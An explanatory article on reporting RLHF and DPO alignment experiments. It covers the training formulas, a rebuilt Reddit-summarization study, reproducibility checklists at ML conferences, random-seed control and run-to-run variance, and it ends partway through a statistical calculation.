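# Reporting alignment experiments: seeds, hyperparameters, run records and results tables

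## What an RLHF or DPO experiment is, and what it means to reproduce one

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO) are methods for training a language model on people's judgements of which of two responses is better. Both start from a model that already writes fluent text and aim to make its answers more like the ones people prefer. In RLHF, developers first fit a second model, the reward model, to these judgements, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. In DPO, they skip the reward model and train on the judgements directly. Researchers usually report the results as a few numbers in a table, such as the share of prompts on which the new model's answer beat a reference answer. To interpret or reproduce such a number, a reader needs a record of which model produced it, how that model was trained,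 and what judged the answers.

RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT. The *RLHF Book*, a textbook covering developments up to 2026, describes it as one part of "post-training", along with instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

### The pipeline and its three formulas

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) provide a good example in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, which rebuilds from scratch OpenAI's 2020 experiment on summarizing Reddit posts. Their models, from the open Pythia family, are tiny by present standards, at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, but the team published the code, the saved models and the logs.

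The work begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developers show a pretrained model posts with human-written summaries, and the model learns to predict each summary one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Next, people compare two summaries of the same post and mark the better one. The developers add to a copy of the SFT model a layer that outputs a single number, the reward, and train this copy to minimize

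$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the post, $y_w$ the summary the labeler preferred and $y_l$ the one the labeler rejected. The reward model, with weights $\phi$, gives a summary $y$ the reward $r_\phi(x,y)$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the gap between two rewards into a probability. This is the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, from 1952, in which a wider gap makes the summary with the higher reward more likely to be chosen. The loss falls as the reward model assigns higher probability to the labelers' choices.

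Then comes the reinforcement learning. The SFT model becomes the "policy", the field's word for the model under training. It writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy's weights in small, bounded steps so that high-scoring summaries become more probable. The quantity that PPO maximizes is the score minus a penalty:

$$R(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

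$\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with weights $\theta$, assigns to the summary. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the SFT model. The logarithm of their ratio measures how far the policy has moved from the reference on this summary, and its average over the policy's own summaries is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this movement is penalized. A high $\beta$ keeps the policy near the SFT model, while a low $\beta$ lets it move far for a small gain in reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that some penalty is necessary because the reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, and because an unpenalized policy can collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

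The same paper introduced DPO, which starts from a known fact about this objective. For any reward $r$, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses that makes the probabilities add up to one. That sum is too expensive to estimate in practice. But solve the equation for the reward, and it becomes $\beta \log (\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for one prompt, so the awkward term cancels, and what remains is a loss on the policy itself:

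$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

No separate penalty appears, but $\beta$ is still there, and the KL constraint enters implicitly through the reference model, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes. In the Reddit experiment the stages looked like this:

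| Stage | Starts from | Trains on | Training runs per model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Pretrained model | 116,722 posts with human summaries | 4 |
| Reward model | SFT model | 92,858 labeled pairs | 4 |
| PPO | SFT model | 1,000,000 summaries that the policy writes during training | 4 |
| DPO | SFT model | The same 92,858 pairs | 4 |

### One pair on both routes

One published example is a post by a 22-year-old who has developed feelings for a friend five years into a relationship. The 6.9-billion-parameter reward model gave a human-written summary of the post a score of −1.66 and a summary by the small SFT model −3.42. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that a labeler compared the two and picked the human-written one. The scores differ by 1.76, so the formula gives that choice a probability of 0.85 and a loss of 0.16. If the labeler had picked the other summary, the loss would be 1.92, and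 training would push the scores towards the opposite order.

In RLHF, the pair only shifts the reward model's weights a little. PPO then works with new summaries, not the pair. The small PPO model's summary of this post scored 2.87, far above the human summary.

DPO uses the pair directly in the policy's loss, a contrast that *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) also draws. At the first step the policy and the reference are identical, so both log-ratios are zero, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Each update pushes the policy towards the preferred summary and away from the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. Huang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05 for both PPO and DPO. At that value, the two log-ratios must differ by about 35 before DPO assigns this pair the same probability of 0.85. If that difference is spread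 evenly over two summaries of about thirty tokens each, a typical length in the dataset, every token's probability has to change by a factor of about 1.8. With $\beta$ at 0.5, a difference of 3.5 would be enough. A report of a DPO experiment that omits $\beta$ therefore leaves out how strongly the training pushed the policy away from the reference.

The derivation makes the two routes look interchangeable, and I would not lean on that.

 

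In practice, DPO's implicit reward ranked held-out pairs less accurately than an explicit reward model did when Huang and colleagues trained both on the same pairs in the same order. This held at all three model sizes and with all four seeds. The implicit rewards of preferred and rejected summaries both tended to fall during training. The loss allows this because it depends only on the gap between them, so DPO can make a preferred answer less probable than it was at the start.

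### What comes out, and how many runs lie behind it

A run is one execution of a training or evaluation program with one configuration and one seed. The configuration is the full set of hyperparameters (settings such as $\beta$ that the developers choose in advance), data versions, templates and software versions. A training seed is the number that initializes the random generators used in training, such as those for data order and sampled responses. An evaluation seed does the same when testers sample from the finished model. A training run produces checkpoints, which are the weights saved at particular points in training. One of these checkpoints is "the trained model" in the report.

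Training also produces reward scores, which are weak evidence of quality. Their zero point is arbitrary, because adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy, as Rafailov and colleagues show. Huang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human summaries averaged zero. A score of 2.87 from one reward model therefore cannot be compared with 2.87 from another. Terrible text can also receive high scores. Two of the PPO runs on the 1-billion-parameter model drifted to KL divergences of around 50 and 85. At $\beta = 0.05$, the KL penalty subtracted about 2.5 and 4.3 from their rewards, but they still reached a higher penalized reward. Their summaries ran words together without spaces, and fewer than 20% of them beat the human references.

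That last figure is a benchmark score from a separate evaluation. Testers sample the new model's response to each test prompt and give it, along with a reference response, to a judge model, which is a language model that decides which response is better. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge picks the new model's response. With GPT-3.5 as judge, the best 6.9-billion-parameter PPO model won nearly 80% of the time against human summaries.

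A win rate depends on the judge and its prompt as well as the models being compared. Rafailov and colleagues compared summaries from the same DPO and PPO models in three ways. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO won 47% of the comparisons when the prompt asked only which summary was better, and 54% when it also asked which was more concise. Human raters preferred the DPO summaries 58% of the time.

The average win rate of the 6.9-billion-parameter PPO model fills a single cell of a results table, but it depends on four SFT runs, four reward-model runs, four PPO runs and at least one evaluation run for each PPO checkpoint, or at least sixteen runs in all. Over the three model sizes, the PPO pipeline took 36 training runs, and Huang and colleagues list each one with its seed, checkpoint and log. Hyperparameter search adds more runs. OpenAI's original experiment swept hyperparameters separately for each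 stage, while the rebuilt version avoided those sweeps by using one learning rate throughout. Rafailov and colleagues needed 22 runs for one figure, a plot of reward against KL divergence for several methods.

### Why preference training is harder to report

An ordinary supervised run has one model, a fixed dataset and a target answer for every example, so publishing these with the settings gives an outsider most of what they need to reproduce it. A PPO run uses several models that depend on one another. The SFT checkpoint initializes both the policy and the reward model, and it also serves as the reference in the KL penalty. The reward model in turn initializes the value model, which predicts the final reward at each token. Changing the SFT checkpoint therefore changes all of these models, even though the report would still list "PPO, $\beta = 0.05$".

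The reward model that the policy is trained against is itself trained, and it is imperfect. In the Reddit experiment, the largest reward model agreed with human labelers on about 69% of validation pairs, and the smallest on about 63%. The *RLHF Book* calls this kind of reward at best a proxy objective and warns that policies over-optimize it. A report therefore has to identify the reward model as carefully as the policy.

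There is also no fixed training set to publish, because the policy generates the million summaries it trains on as it learns. Each update affects the later ones, so a small early difference in the seed or the software can grow. Another language model, with its own version and prompt, then judges the results.

DPO is easier to reproduce in this respect because it needs no reward model and no sampling during training. It still needs a reference model, which is easy to overlook. Rafailov and colleagues had no SFT model for their dialogue experiment, so they made one by fine-tuning a pretrained model on the preferred responses. Using the same preference pairs and the same $\beta$ with another reference model would be a different experiment.

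### Reproducing, replicating and reaching the same conclusion

Reproducing a result means obtaining it again from the original code and data, while replicating it means testing the claim with a new implementation or setup. The computing society ACM has used the words in roughly this way for the badges it awards to papers since 2020, when its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* swapped the two definitions. The terms on older badges therefore have the opposite meanings. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) counts a study as a replication only if it collected its own data.

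Usage in machine learning is even looser. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) reviewed 101 papers in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* and found eight different concerns grouped under reproducibility. Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar (2024), in *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?*, count an outsider's reimplementation as a kind of reproduction. Huang and colleagues also call their work a reproduction, although it is a replication in ACM's terms because it uses new code and different base models.

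*The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (Gundersen, 2020) distinguishes three degrees of reproducibility, based on how closely the second result matches the first. In the first, the outcome is the same, which for a summarization model means the same summaries. In the second, the outcome may differ, but the same analysis still supports the same interpretation, as when the summaries differ but the win rate is similar. In the third, both the outcome and the analysis may differ, but the conclusion holds, as when another judge and another metric still put PPO ahead of SFT. The National Academies expect near-bitwise agreement in many cases of reproduction, and treat replication as a matter of degree. Near-bitwise agreement is a demanding standard for a PPO run, and a paper that promises "reproducible results" should specify which of the three degrees it means.

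Strict reproduction can become impossible within a few years, as an attempt to repeat OpenAI's 2019 RLHF work shows. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) compares OpenAI's original code with a new implementation. Part of the original data was corrupted or lost, so the developers substituted similar datasets. The original code ran only on a machine with eight graphics processors of one particular type and memory size. The new code still produced nearly identical learning curves, which is good evidence for the method but cannot confirm the exact numbers OpenAI obtained in 2019.

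Only a rerun of the stated configuration can show that it produces the number in a results table. If a replication changes the setup and gets a different win rate, the method may be fragile or the original figure may be a mistake. Gundersen sees little if any value in having someone else run the same program on the same hardware, and Desai and colleagues also rank bare repetition lowest, because a finding earns trust by surviving deliberate changes. They are right about testing whether a general claim is true, but they undervalue repetition as a check on a results table.

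Because the pipeline has stages, researchers can repeat part of an experiment even when they can't repeat all of it. Desai and colleagues point out that retraining a large model is often infeasible, and that researchers then evaluate it instead. Anyone with the final checkpoint, the test prompts and the judge's settings can recompute a win rate without training anything, and anyone who also has the SFT checkpoint and the reward model can repeat the PPO stage alone.

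## What conference and journal checklists ask authors to report

Outsiders can repeat only the parts of an experiment that its authors documented, and authors tend to decide what to document when they submit the paper. Conferences try to influence that decision with checklists on which authors state, for example, whether the paper has error bars and how much computing the experiments took. The checklists cover much of what a reader of an RLHF or DPO paper needs, but they omit several settings that matter mainly in preference training, and reviewers have little obligation to check the answers.

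### Origins in reinforcement learning

The checklists grew out of problems with reinforcement learning results. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Peter Henderson and colleagues ran one algorithm ten times with the same hyperparameters and different seeds, then averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two learning curves looked as if they belonged to different algorithms. Joelle Pineau, a co-author, later led a reproducibility program for the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2019. The program included a checklist, a code submission policy and a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce papers. Her group's 2020 report on the program still shapes rules elsewhere. *Reproducibility*, part of the 2026 rules for the general AI conference IJCAI, cites the report for the principle that the same data and analytical tools should yield the reported results.

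The conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) soon followed with their own reproducibility checklist in 2020, building on *Show Your Work*, a 2019 paper by Jesse Dodge and colleagues. ACL Rolling Review, their shared reviewing service, had been pointing authors to separate forms for ethics and reproducibility. In December 2021 it introduced a new form, which it described in *Arr Changes December* (2021) as intended to "inform and educate". The current version also borrows heavily from the 2021 NeurIPS checklist, on which the current NeurIPS form is based too.

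### The two detailed forms

NeurIPS 2026 has authors complete a checklist of sixteen questions, answering each with Yes, No or N/A and justifying the answer in a sentence or two. The organizers desk-reject papers that lack the checklist, meaning they reject them before review. Five of the questions directly concern repeating an experiment.

Authors state whether the paper gives all the training and test details that a reader needs to understand the results, including data splits, hyperparameters and how they chose them. They also state whether the main results have error bars or an equivalent. Under the guidelines, authors should name the source of variation behind the bars, such as initialization or the train/test split, and specify whether the bars show standard deviation or standard error. For compute, authors should give the hardware, memory and time for each run, estimate the total,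 and disclose whether the whole project used more compute than the reported experiments, for instance on failed runs.

For failed runs, NeurIPS asks only for the compute they used, while the ACL Rolling Review form asks for the results of a hyperparameter search, including trials that authors stopped early or that performed worse. The form also asks authors to explain how they selected the final model and to state whether a number comes from a single run, an average or the best of several seeds. If they report a test result, they should also report the same model's validation result, so that others can confirm a reproduction without using the test set. The form covers software versions too, because two implementations of the same metric can give slightly different scores.

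Neither form has a question about the seed values, so an author can describe the spread of results over five seeds and answer Yes without reporting which five seeds were used.

Authors can answer "No" to the NeurIPS checklist question about releasing code, and reviewers cannot reject a paper merely for withholding code unless the code is central to the contribution, as with a new benchmark. Authors who release code should supply the exact command and environment, with scripts for both the new method and the baselines. The ACL form has no separate question about releasing code.

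A No elsewhere is also generally acceptable on both forms if authors give a reason. NeurIPS gives the example that error bars would have taken too much computation. The main exception is the broadest question, which asks whether the paper discloses everything needed to reproduce its main results. NeurIPS warns that reviewers will look badly on a No there for papers with experiments. ACL Rolling Review reserves desk rejection for submissions that systematically give neither a relevant section nor a justification. It can also reject submissions over incorrect or misleading answers, according to its *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025).

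This leniency seems right to me for admitting papers, because a strict rule would exclude every team that can afford only one PPO run.

 

A paper that reports a single run gives the reader one number and no indication of how much a second run's result would have differed.

### Lighter rules at ICLR, ICML and TMLR

Some other venues require less of authors. ICLR 2027 strongly encourages, but does not require, a one-paragraph reproducibility statement. The statement should point to the parts of the paper, appendix and supplement that contain the details, rather than repeat them. The guidelines do require a statement on the use of AI.

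ICML's 2026 author instructions have no checklist, but ICML encourages authors to submit code and considers reproducibility in its decisions. Reviewers choose whether to read the appendices, so anything critical to judging the paper has to fit in the eight pages of main text. For a DPO paper, that is a good reason to report $\beta$, the reference model and the judge in the main text.

Under the *Acceptance Criteria* of the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), reviewers ask whether convincing evidence supports a paper's claims. If it doesn't, authors can run more experiments or claim less. A team with a single PPO run could therefore report what happened in that run and drop the claim that its method is better in general. Under TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*, the editors may also retract a paper whose findings turn out to be wrong through honest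 error.

TMLR awards a certification to reproduction studies only if they add something beyond simple verification, such as new baselines or analysis. Rerunning a published configuration and confirming that the table was correct is useful work, but it would be hard to publish there.

### An RLHF experiment, item by item

The Reddit summarization experiment that Huang and colleagues rebuilt is a convenient test case for the two detailed forms. The table lists the information a reader would need to interpret or repeat the experiment's win rates, and whether a question on the forms or its guidelines would prompt an author to report it.

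| What the reader needs | NeurIPS | ACL Rolling Review |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta$, learning rate and other hyperparameters | Yes | Yes |
| Spread across runs | Yes | Yes |
| Seed values | No | No |
| Reward-model version | Only as an existing asset | Only as an existing asset |
| Judge version | Only as an existing asset | As an asset or evaluation software |
| Judge prompt | Not by name | Not by name |
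| Chat template | Not by name | Under data preprocessing |
| KL estimator | No | No |
| Checkpoint-selection rule | Not by name | Yes |
| Tuning budget | Indirectly, through total compute | Through search results and total compute |
| Compute spent on failed runs | Yes | Yes |

The questions about versions appear among the items on crediting other people's work. They would prompt an author to identify a reward model downloaded from a public repository. Huang and colleagues trained their own reward models, four at each model size, and no item specifically covers which of the four scored which policy.

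Both forms ask for the full text of the instructions given to human participants, including paid raters, but not for the prompt given to a judge model that replaces them. The wording of that prompt matters just as much. In the comparison by Rafailov and colleagues, DPO went from narrowly behind PPO to narrowly ahead when the judge's prompt also stressed conciseness.

The chat template is the fixed layout of markers and line breaks that a program puts around each message before the model reads it. An author might reasonably describe it under preprocessing, or not think of it. The KL estimator is the formula that turns the probabilities of sampled tokens into an estimate of how far the policy has moved from the reference. Developers can choose between several estimators, so the penalty may differ between two papers with the same $\beta$.

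Both forms better cover the tuning budget, which is the number of configurations or runs tried before choosing one to report. But an author can satisfy both with one total for the whole project, which would hide that the new method was tuned over forty configurations and the baseline over two.

Read strictly, the NeurIPS checklist already covers all of this, because its broadest question is about *all* the information needed to reproduce the main results. But an author who has forgotten about the KL estimator will still answer Yes in good faith. A checklist helps mostly by reminding people of things they would otherwise overlook, and it can only remind them of things it names. A form that also has to serve theorists and roboticists can't name everything, so a short supplement for preference training would be more practical than a longer general list.

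### What two recent papers disclose

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) includes an unusually specific reproducibility statement. The paper studies online DPO, in which the policy generates new responses throughout training and a judge labels pairs of them. It compares selecting the most informative pairs with picking pairs at random, and finds that selection brings little or no gain in win rate.

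The statement includes a promise to release the training and evaluation code, the exact judge prompts, and configuration files covering the full grid of models, datasets, judges and seeds. It also lists dataset splits, preprocessing and the commands for the benchmark software. The appendix identifies each open reward model by its full repository name and gives the seeds as 42, 43 and 44. These details fill several of the gaps in the table above.

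Some gaps remain. The two printed hyperparameter tables list the learning rate, batch size and number of steps but not $\beta$, so a reader has to look for it in the released files. The GPT-5 judges are identified by general product names, without dated versions. It is also hard to tell which judge produced the win rate, because the method section describes a separate judge for evaluation, while the metrics section attributes the win rate to whichever judge the experiment used.

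When Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, a small open model, on randomly chosen pairs labeled by a reward model called Beaver, its average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 9.55 points, with a standard deviation of 15.90 over three seeds. Two runs that barely changed and one that lost about 28 points would produce those figures. The researchers attribute the spread to collapses in individual runs, which reporting only the mean would have hidden.

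A completed checklist would still not have revealed the team's worst failure. In one Gemma-2B run with Beaver, all sixteen sampled responses were empty from step 500 onwards, while the win rate according to the reward model was above 0.70. The team noticed because it also measured response length and printed examples, and neither checklist includes those steps.

The reporting statement in *ADPO* (Wang, 2025) looks thorough but leaves the paper's error figures ambiguous. The paper proposes a variant of DPO and tests it largely on small networks that choose among four candidates, not on language models. Under the heading "Reporting standards", Wang promises the mean and standard error over ten seeds, significance tests for every claimed improvement, and equal training steps for all methods, but later describes the same plus-or-minus figures as standard deviations. With ten seeds, a standard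 deviation is about three times the standard error, so a reader can't tell how wide the spread was. The NeurIPS guidelines warn against this ambiguity.

Better reporting would not fix a larger problem, which is that the baseline Wang calls standard DPO has no reference model, although the original DPO loss contains one. Wang's new method does have a reference model, trained briefly on clean data before the noisy training began. The paper discloses all of this, so an author could truthfully answer Yes to the question about settings. But the reported gains of 12% to 93% are still little evidence about DPO as Rafailov and colleagues defined it.

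### Whether checklists change practice

The largest body of evidence comes from the ACL family of conferences (*CL), which introduced a checklist in 2020. *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) analyzes 10,405 anonymous responses to it. After the checklist was introduced, authors reported efficiency, validation performance, summary statistics and hyperparameters more often. Submissions with more Yes answers had a higher acceptance rate.

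The first finding is encouraging, but it comes from a before-and-after comparison with no control group. Concern about reproducibility was already rising in those years, so some of the increase might have happened without the form. The link with acceptance is even harder to interpret. Careful authors probably give more Yes answers and also write better papers. Reviewers may also reward the answers themselves, which would give authors a reason to answer generously despite what the conferences promise about an honest No.

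When the organizers of the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC) announced its 2023 edition, they credited checklists and mandatory code submission together with improving what authors provide. They are well placed to notice a change, but their account doesn't show how much each measure contributed. Requiring code could plausibly matter more than asking about it on a checklist.

Another objection is that authors grade themselves. NeurIPS tells authors on the form that reviewers will use the answers as one factor in their evaluation. But in its handbook, NeurIPS (2026) only invites reviewers to "feel free" to use the checklist as a tool, and does not require them to read the supplementary material. ICLR and ICML don't require it either. A reviewer can therefore meet every obligation without opening the code, the configuration files or the appendix that a Yes answer refers to.

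NeurIPS publishes the completed checklist with each accepted paper, and the ACL conferences have done so since EMNLP 2025. Outsiders could therefore take a random sample of these checklists and compare every Yes with the corresponding paper. This would measure how reliable the answers are far more directly than counting them does.

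## Controlling random seeds and measuring how much results vary between runs

A seed initializes a random number generator, a formula that produces a long sequence of random-looking numbers, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. By fixing the seed, a developer can in principle repeat every shuffle and every sampled word of a training run. Repeating the run with only the seed changed shows how much the result varies by chance. For both uses, the developer needs to know where randomness enters the pipeline. In preference training, it enters in several places, often spread over more than one program.

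### Where a pipeline uses random numbers

| Stage | Random choices |
|---|---|
| SFT | Order of the examples; dropout, if it is on |
| Reward model | Initial weights of the reward layer; order of the pairs; dropout |
| PPO | Order of the prompts on each pass; every token of every sampled response; dropout |
| DPO | Order of the pairs; dropout; the pairs themselves, if developers build them from sampled responses |
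| Evaluation | Sampled responses; the order in which the judge sees two responses; the judge's own sampling |

In the reward model, only the output layer starts with random weights. Huang and colleagues drew them from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d+1}$, where $d$ is the width of the model's internal representation. OpenAI's original paper gives $1/(d+1)$, but the original code uses the square root. The same seed would produce different weights under the two formulas.

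Dropout switches off randomly chosen parts of the network during training to prevent overfitting. Huang and colleagues disabled it at every stage. With dropout on, the policy gives the same summary a different probability each time, which makes the KL penalty unreliable and disturbs PPO's updates.

PPO uses by far the most random numbers. To sample its million summaries, the program in the Reddit experiment went through the training posts more than eight times and reshuffled them after each pass. It sampled 53 tokens for every summary, even if the summary ended sooner, so a single run made 53 million random draws.

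Newer methods add more random steps. *QLPO* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains models to give shorter answers to problems. It generates sixteen answers per problem, sorts them into four groups by correctness and length, and randomly draws eight from these groups for the update. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) uses DPO to train a model that turns another model's internal activations into readable text. For each input, the method samples eight candidate texts and pairs a high-scoring one with the lowest-scoring one. Changing the seed for this sampling changes the contents of the DPO dataset, not just its order.

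### Setting and logging the generators

Python's standard library, NumPy and PyTorch each have their own generator, so a training script normally sets three:

```python
random.seed(seed)
numpy.random.seed(seed)
torch.manual_seed(seed)
```

These lines set the seed only for the process that runs them. An inference engine that generates responses in a separate process needs its own seed, and so does the evaluation script. Training on several GPUs usually runs one process per GPU. If all the processes start from the same seed, they make the same random draws for different prompts, so developers commonly add the process number to a base seed. The results then depend partly on the number of GPUs, so anyone repeating the run needs to know it.

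Separate random number generators for data order, initial weights and sampling are safer than a single shared one. With a shared generator, an extra draw anywhere in the program shifts every draw after it. A developer who adds a diagnostic that samples a few responses could change the order of the training data without noticing.

The log should contain every seed, the number of processes and the identifiers of the examples in the first few batches. Readers can use the identifiers to check whether two runs processed the data in the same order. Each checkpoint should include the state of the random number generators, because a run that resumes after a crash would otherwise restart the random sequence or continue from the wrong place.

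Huang and colleagues list the same four seeds (44413, 55513, 66613 and 77713) for SFT, reward modeling and PPO, so each PPO run seems to build on the SFT and reward models trained with its seed. If so, the spread across the four PPO runs includes random variation from all three stages. An experiment that starts from a downloaded checkpoint varies only the last stage, and its results may look more stable for that reason alone.

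### Why the same seed can give a different run

Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the sum. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, the numbers between 256 and 512 come in steps of two. Adding 1 to 256 therefore gives 256 again, and adding another 1 still gives 256. If the two 1s are added first, the total is 258. Graphics processors usually keep running totals in a more precise format, which makes the errors much smaller but does not remove them.

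A graphics processor splits a long sum into parts, adds them in parallel and combines the results. The split, and therefore the rounding error, can depend on the chip, the software version and the batch size, which is the number of prompts processed together. On a shared server, the batch includes other people's requests. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different token probabilities between runs, even with the same model and seed. Setting the sampling temperature to zero makes the model always choose the most probable token, which removes the random draws but not the rounding differences. If two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and everything after that token may differ.

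Huang and colleagues measured one small numerical difference of this kind. Their training program added filler tokens on the right of each text to equalize lengths, but generation required filler on the left of the prompt. Switching sides changed the 6.9-billion-parameter reward model's average score by about 0.0005, which they reasonably call negligible. Small shifts in token probabilities are harder to dismiss because PPO samples so many tokens. If rounding changed one sampled token in a million between two otherwise identical PPO runs in the Reddit experiment, it would change about 53 tokens over a full run. The first change would appear, on average, after about 37 of the roughly 1,950 batches, and the two runs would train on different summaries from then on.

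In DPO on a fixed set of pairs, rounding still changes the weights a little but not the training data, so two runs with the same seed should stay closer together.

Developers of large reinforcement learning systems often generate responses with one program and compute the weight updates with another. Chen and colleagues, for example, generate responses with vLLM, a fast inference engine, and train with FSDP, which divides a model among processors. PPO and related algorithms scale each update by the probability of a token under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. If the two programs compute slightly different probabilities for the same weights, the algorithm treats the responses as coming from a slightly different policy than the one that generated them.

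The error can grow with the length of the answer. If the programs disagree by about 0.1% on the probability of each token in a 9,256-token answer, and the errors are random and independent, the probability of the whole answer will be off by roughly 10%. It will be off by a factor of about 10,000 if the errors are all in the same direction. Running more seeds would not average out such a bias, because every run uses the same two programs. A replication with another inference engine could therefore get a different mean as well as a different spread.

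Developers can test for the mismatch before the first update, when the current policy and the generating policy have the same weights, so every ratio should equal one. Huang and colleagues point out that dropout also breaks this equality. Developers could detect either fault by logging the largest gap between the two programs' probabilities for the same tokens.

PyTorch has a setting that forces deterministic algorithms where they exist and raises an error where they do not. Engineers can also write inference code that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Both can slow the program down, and neither guarantees the same output on a different chip. An easier precaution is to run one seed twice and report the gap between the results, which is variation the seed does not control. Runs that differ for this reason are still valid repeats for measuring spread.

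### Training seeds and evaluation seeds

A result described as a "mean over five seeds" may come from five trained models, or from one trained model whose answers the testers sampled five times. These measure different things. If researchers train $T$ models and evaluate each one $E$ times, the variance of the average score is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{train}}^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{eval}}^2}{TE}$$

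Here $\sigma_{\text{train}}$ is the standard deviation between models trained with different seeds, and $\sigma_{\text{eval}}$ is the standard deviation between repeated evaluations of one model. Increasing $E$ shrinks only the second term. (The choice of test prompts adds a further uncertainty that neither term includes.)

Suppose the training spread is 1.4 points and the evaluation spread is 0.3 points. A team that trains one model and samples it five times will calculate a standard error of 0.13 points. The true uncertainty about the method's average performance is about 1.4 points, ten times as large. Training five models and evaluating each once would reduce that uncertainty to 0.64 points.

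Chen and colleagues sample sixteen answers per problem on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and three per problem on their other benchmarks, which reduces evaluation noise. They separately repeat the training with three seeds.

*Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (Mohsin, Umer and Fox, 2026) plots the win rate of a model during DPO training, with error bars for variability "across evaluation batches and runs". Each bar combines differences between batches of test problems with differences between runs, so a reader can't tell how much the curve would change in a second training run.

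Zhao and colleagues report a mean and standard deviation over five seeds for both the SFT model and the model after DPO. Their description could mean that they trained five separate SFT models, or that they trained one and sampled from it with five evaluation seeds. In the second case, the standard deviation for the SFT model would not include variation from SFT training. Researchers could prevent this ambiguity by listing which stages they reran for each seed.

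### Four seeds in the 2024 PPO reproduction

The Reddit experiment shows how much the spread depends on the quantity. Across four seeds, the reward models had these results on validation data, as means and standard deviations:

| Reward model | Accuracy | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.628 ± 0.002 | 2.114 ± 0.939 |
| 2.8B | 0.669 ± 0.003 | 0.925 ± 2.386 |
| 6.9B | 0.689 ± 0.004 | 4.783 ± 1.545 |

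At 2.8 billion parameters, the four models had nearly identical accuracy but very different average rewards. The zero point of the rewards is arbitrary, so each seed can settle at a different level. Training was very stable in accuracy, which is what matters for ranking summaries, though it would look unstable from the rewards alone.

The accuracy figures are also less stable on small or unfamiliar parts of the data. The validation set includes news articles, a kind of text the reward models never trained on. On the news pairs that labelers marked with confidence level 2, the smallest reward model's accuracy was 0.641 ± 0.139, so a single seed could easily have produced a much higher or lower figure.

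PPO was much less predictable. The four 1-billion-parameter runs had the same hyperparameters, but two of them collapsed into run-together text. A team that trained only one model would have had an even chance of getting a failed run, and could not have told whether the method or the seed caused the failure. Averaging the four runs would be little better, because the result would fall between the two groups and would not describe either.

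The collapses occurred only at the smallest size, but four runs without a collapse at a larger size are weak evidence that collapse is rare there. If half of all runs at that size collapsed, four in a row would avoid it about 6% of the time.

One of the three Gemma-2B runs by Oh and colleagues also collapsed, while accuracy barely changed in the other two. The usual 95% interval for the average change in accuracy runs from a loss of 49 points to a gain of 30, but it assumes a roughly bell-shaped spread, which these results do not have. Listing all three results would be far more informative than any summary.

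### A worked example with three training seeds

Chen and colleagues compared QLPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method related to PPO that scores each answer against other answers to the same problem. They trained two models with three seeds each, averaged the results over five benchmarks, and reported the mean and standard deviation across seeds. The reward in these experiments depends on whether an answer is correct, not on human preferences, but the calculation would be the same for a win rate.

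For two methods with $n$ runs each, means $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_2$ and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, the $t$ statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n + s_2^2/n}}$$

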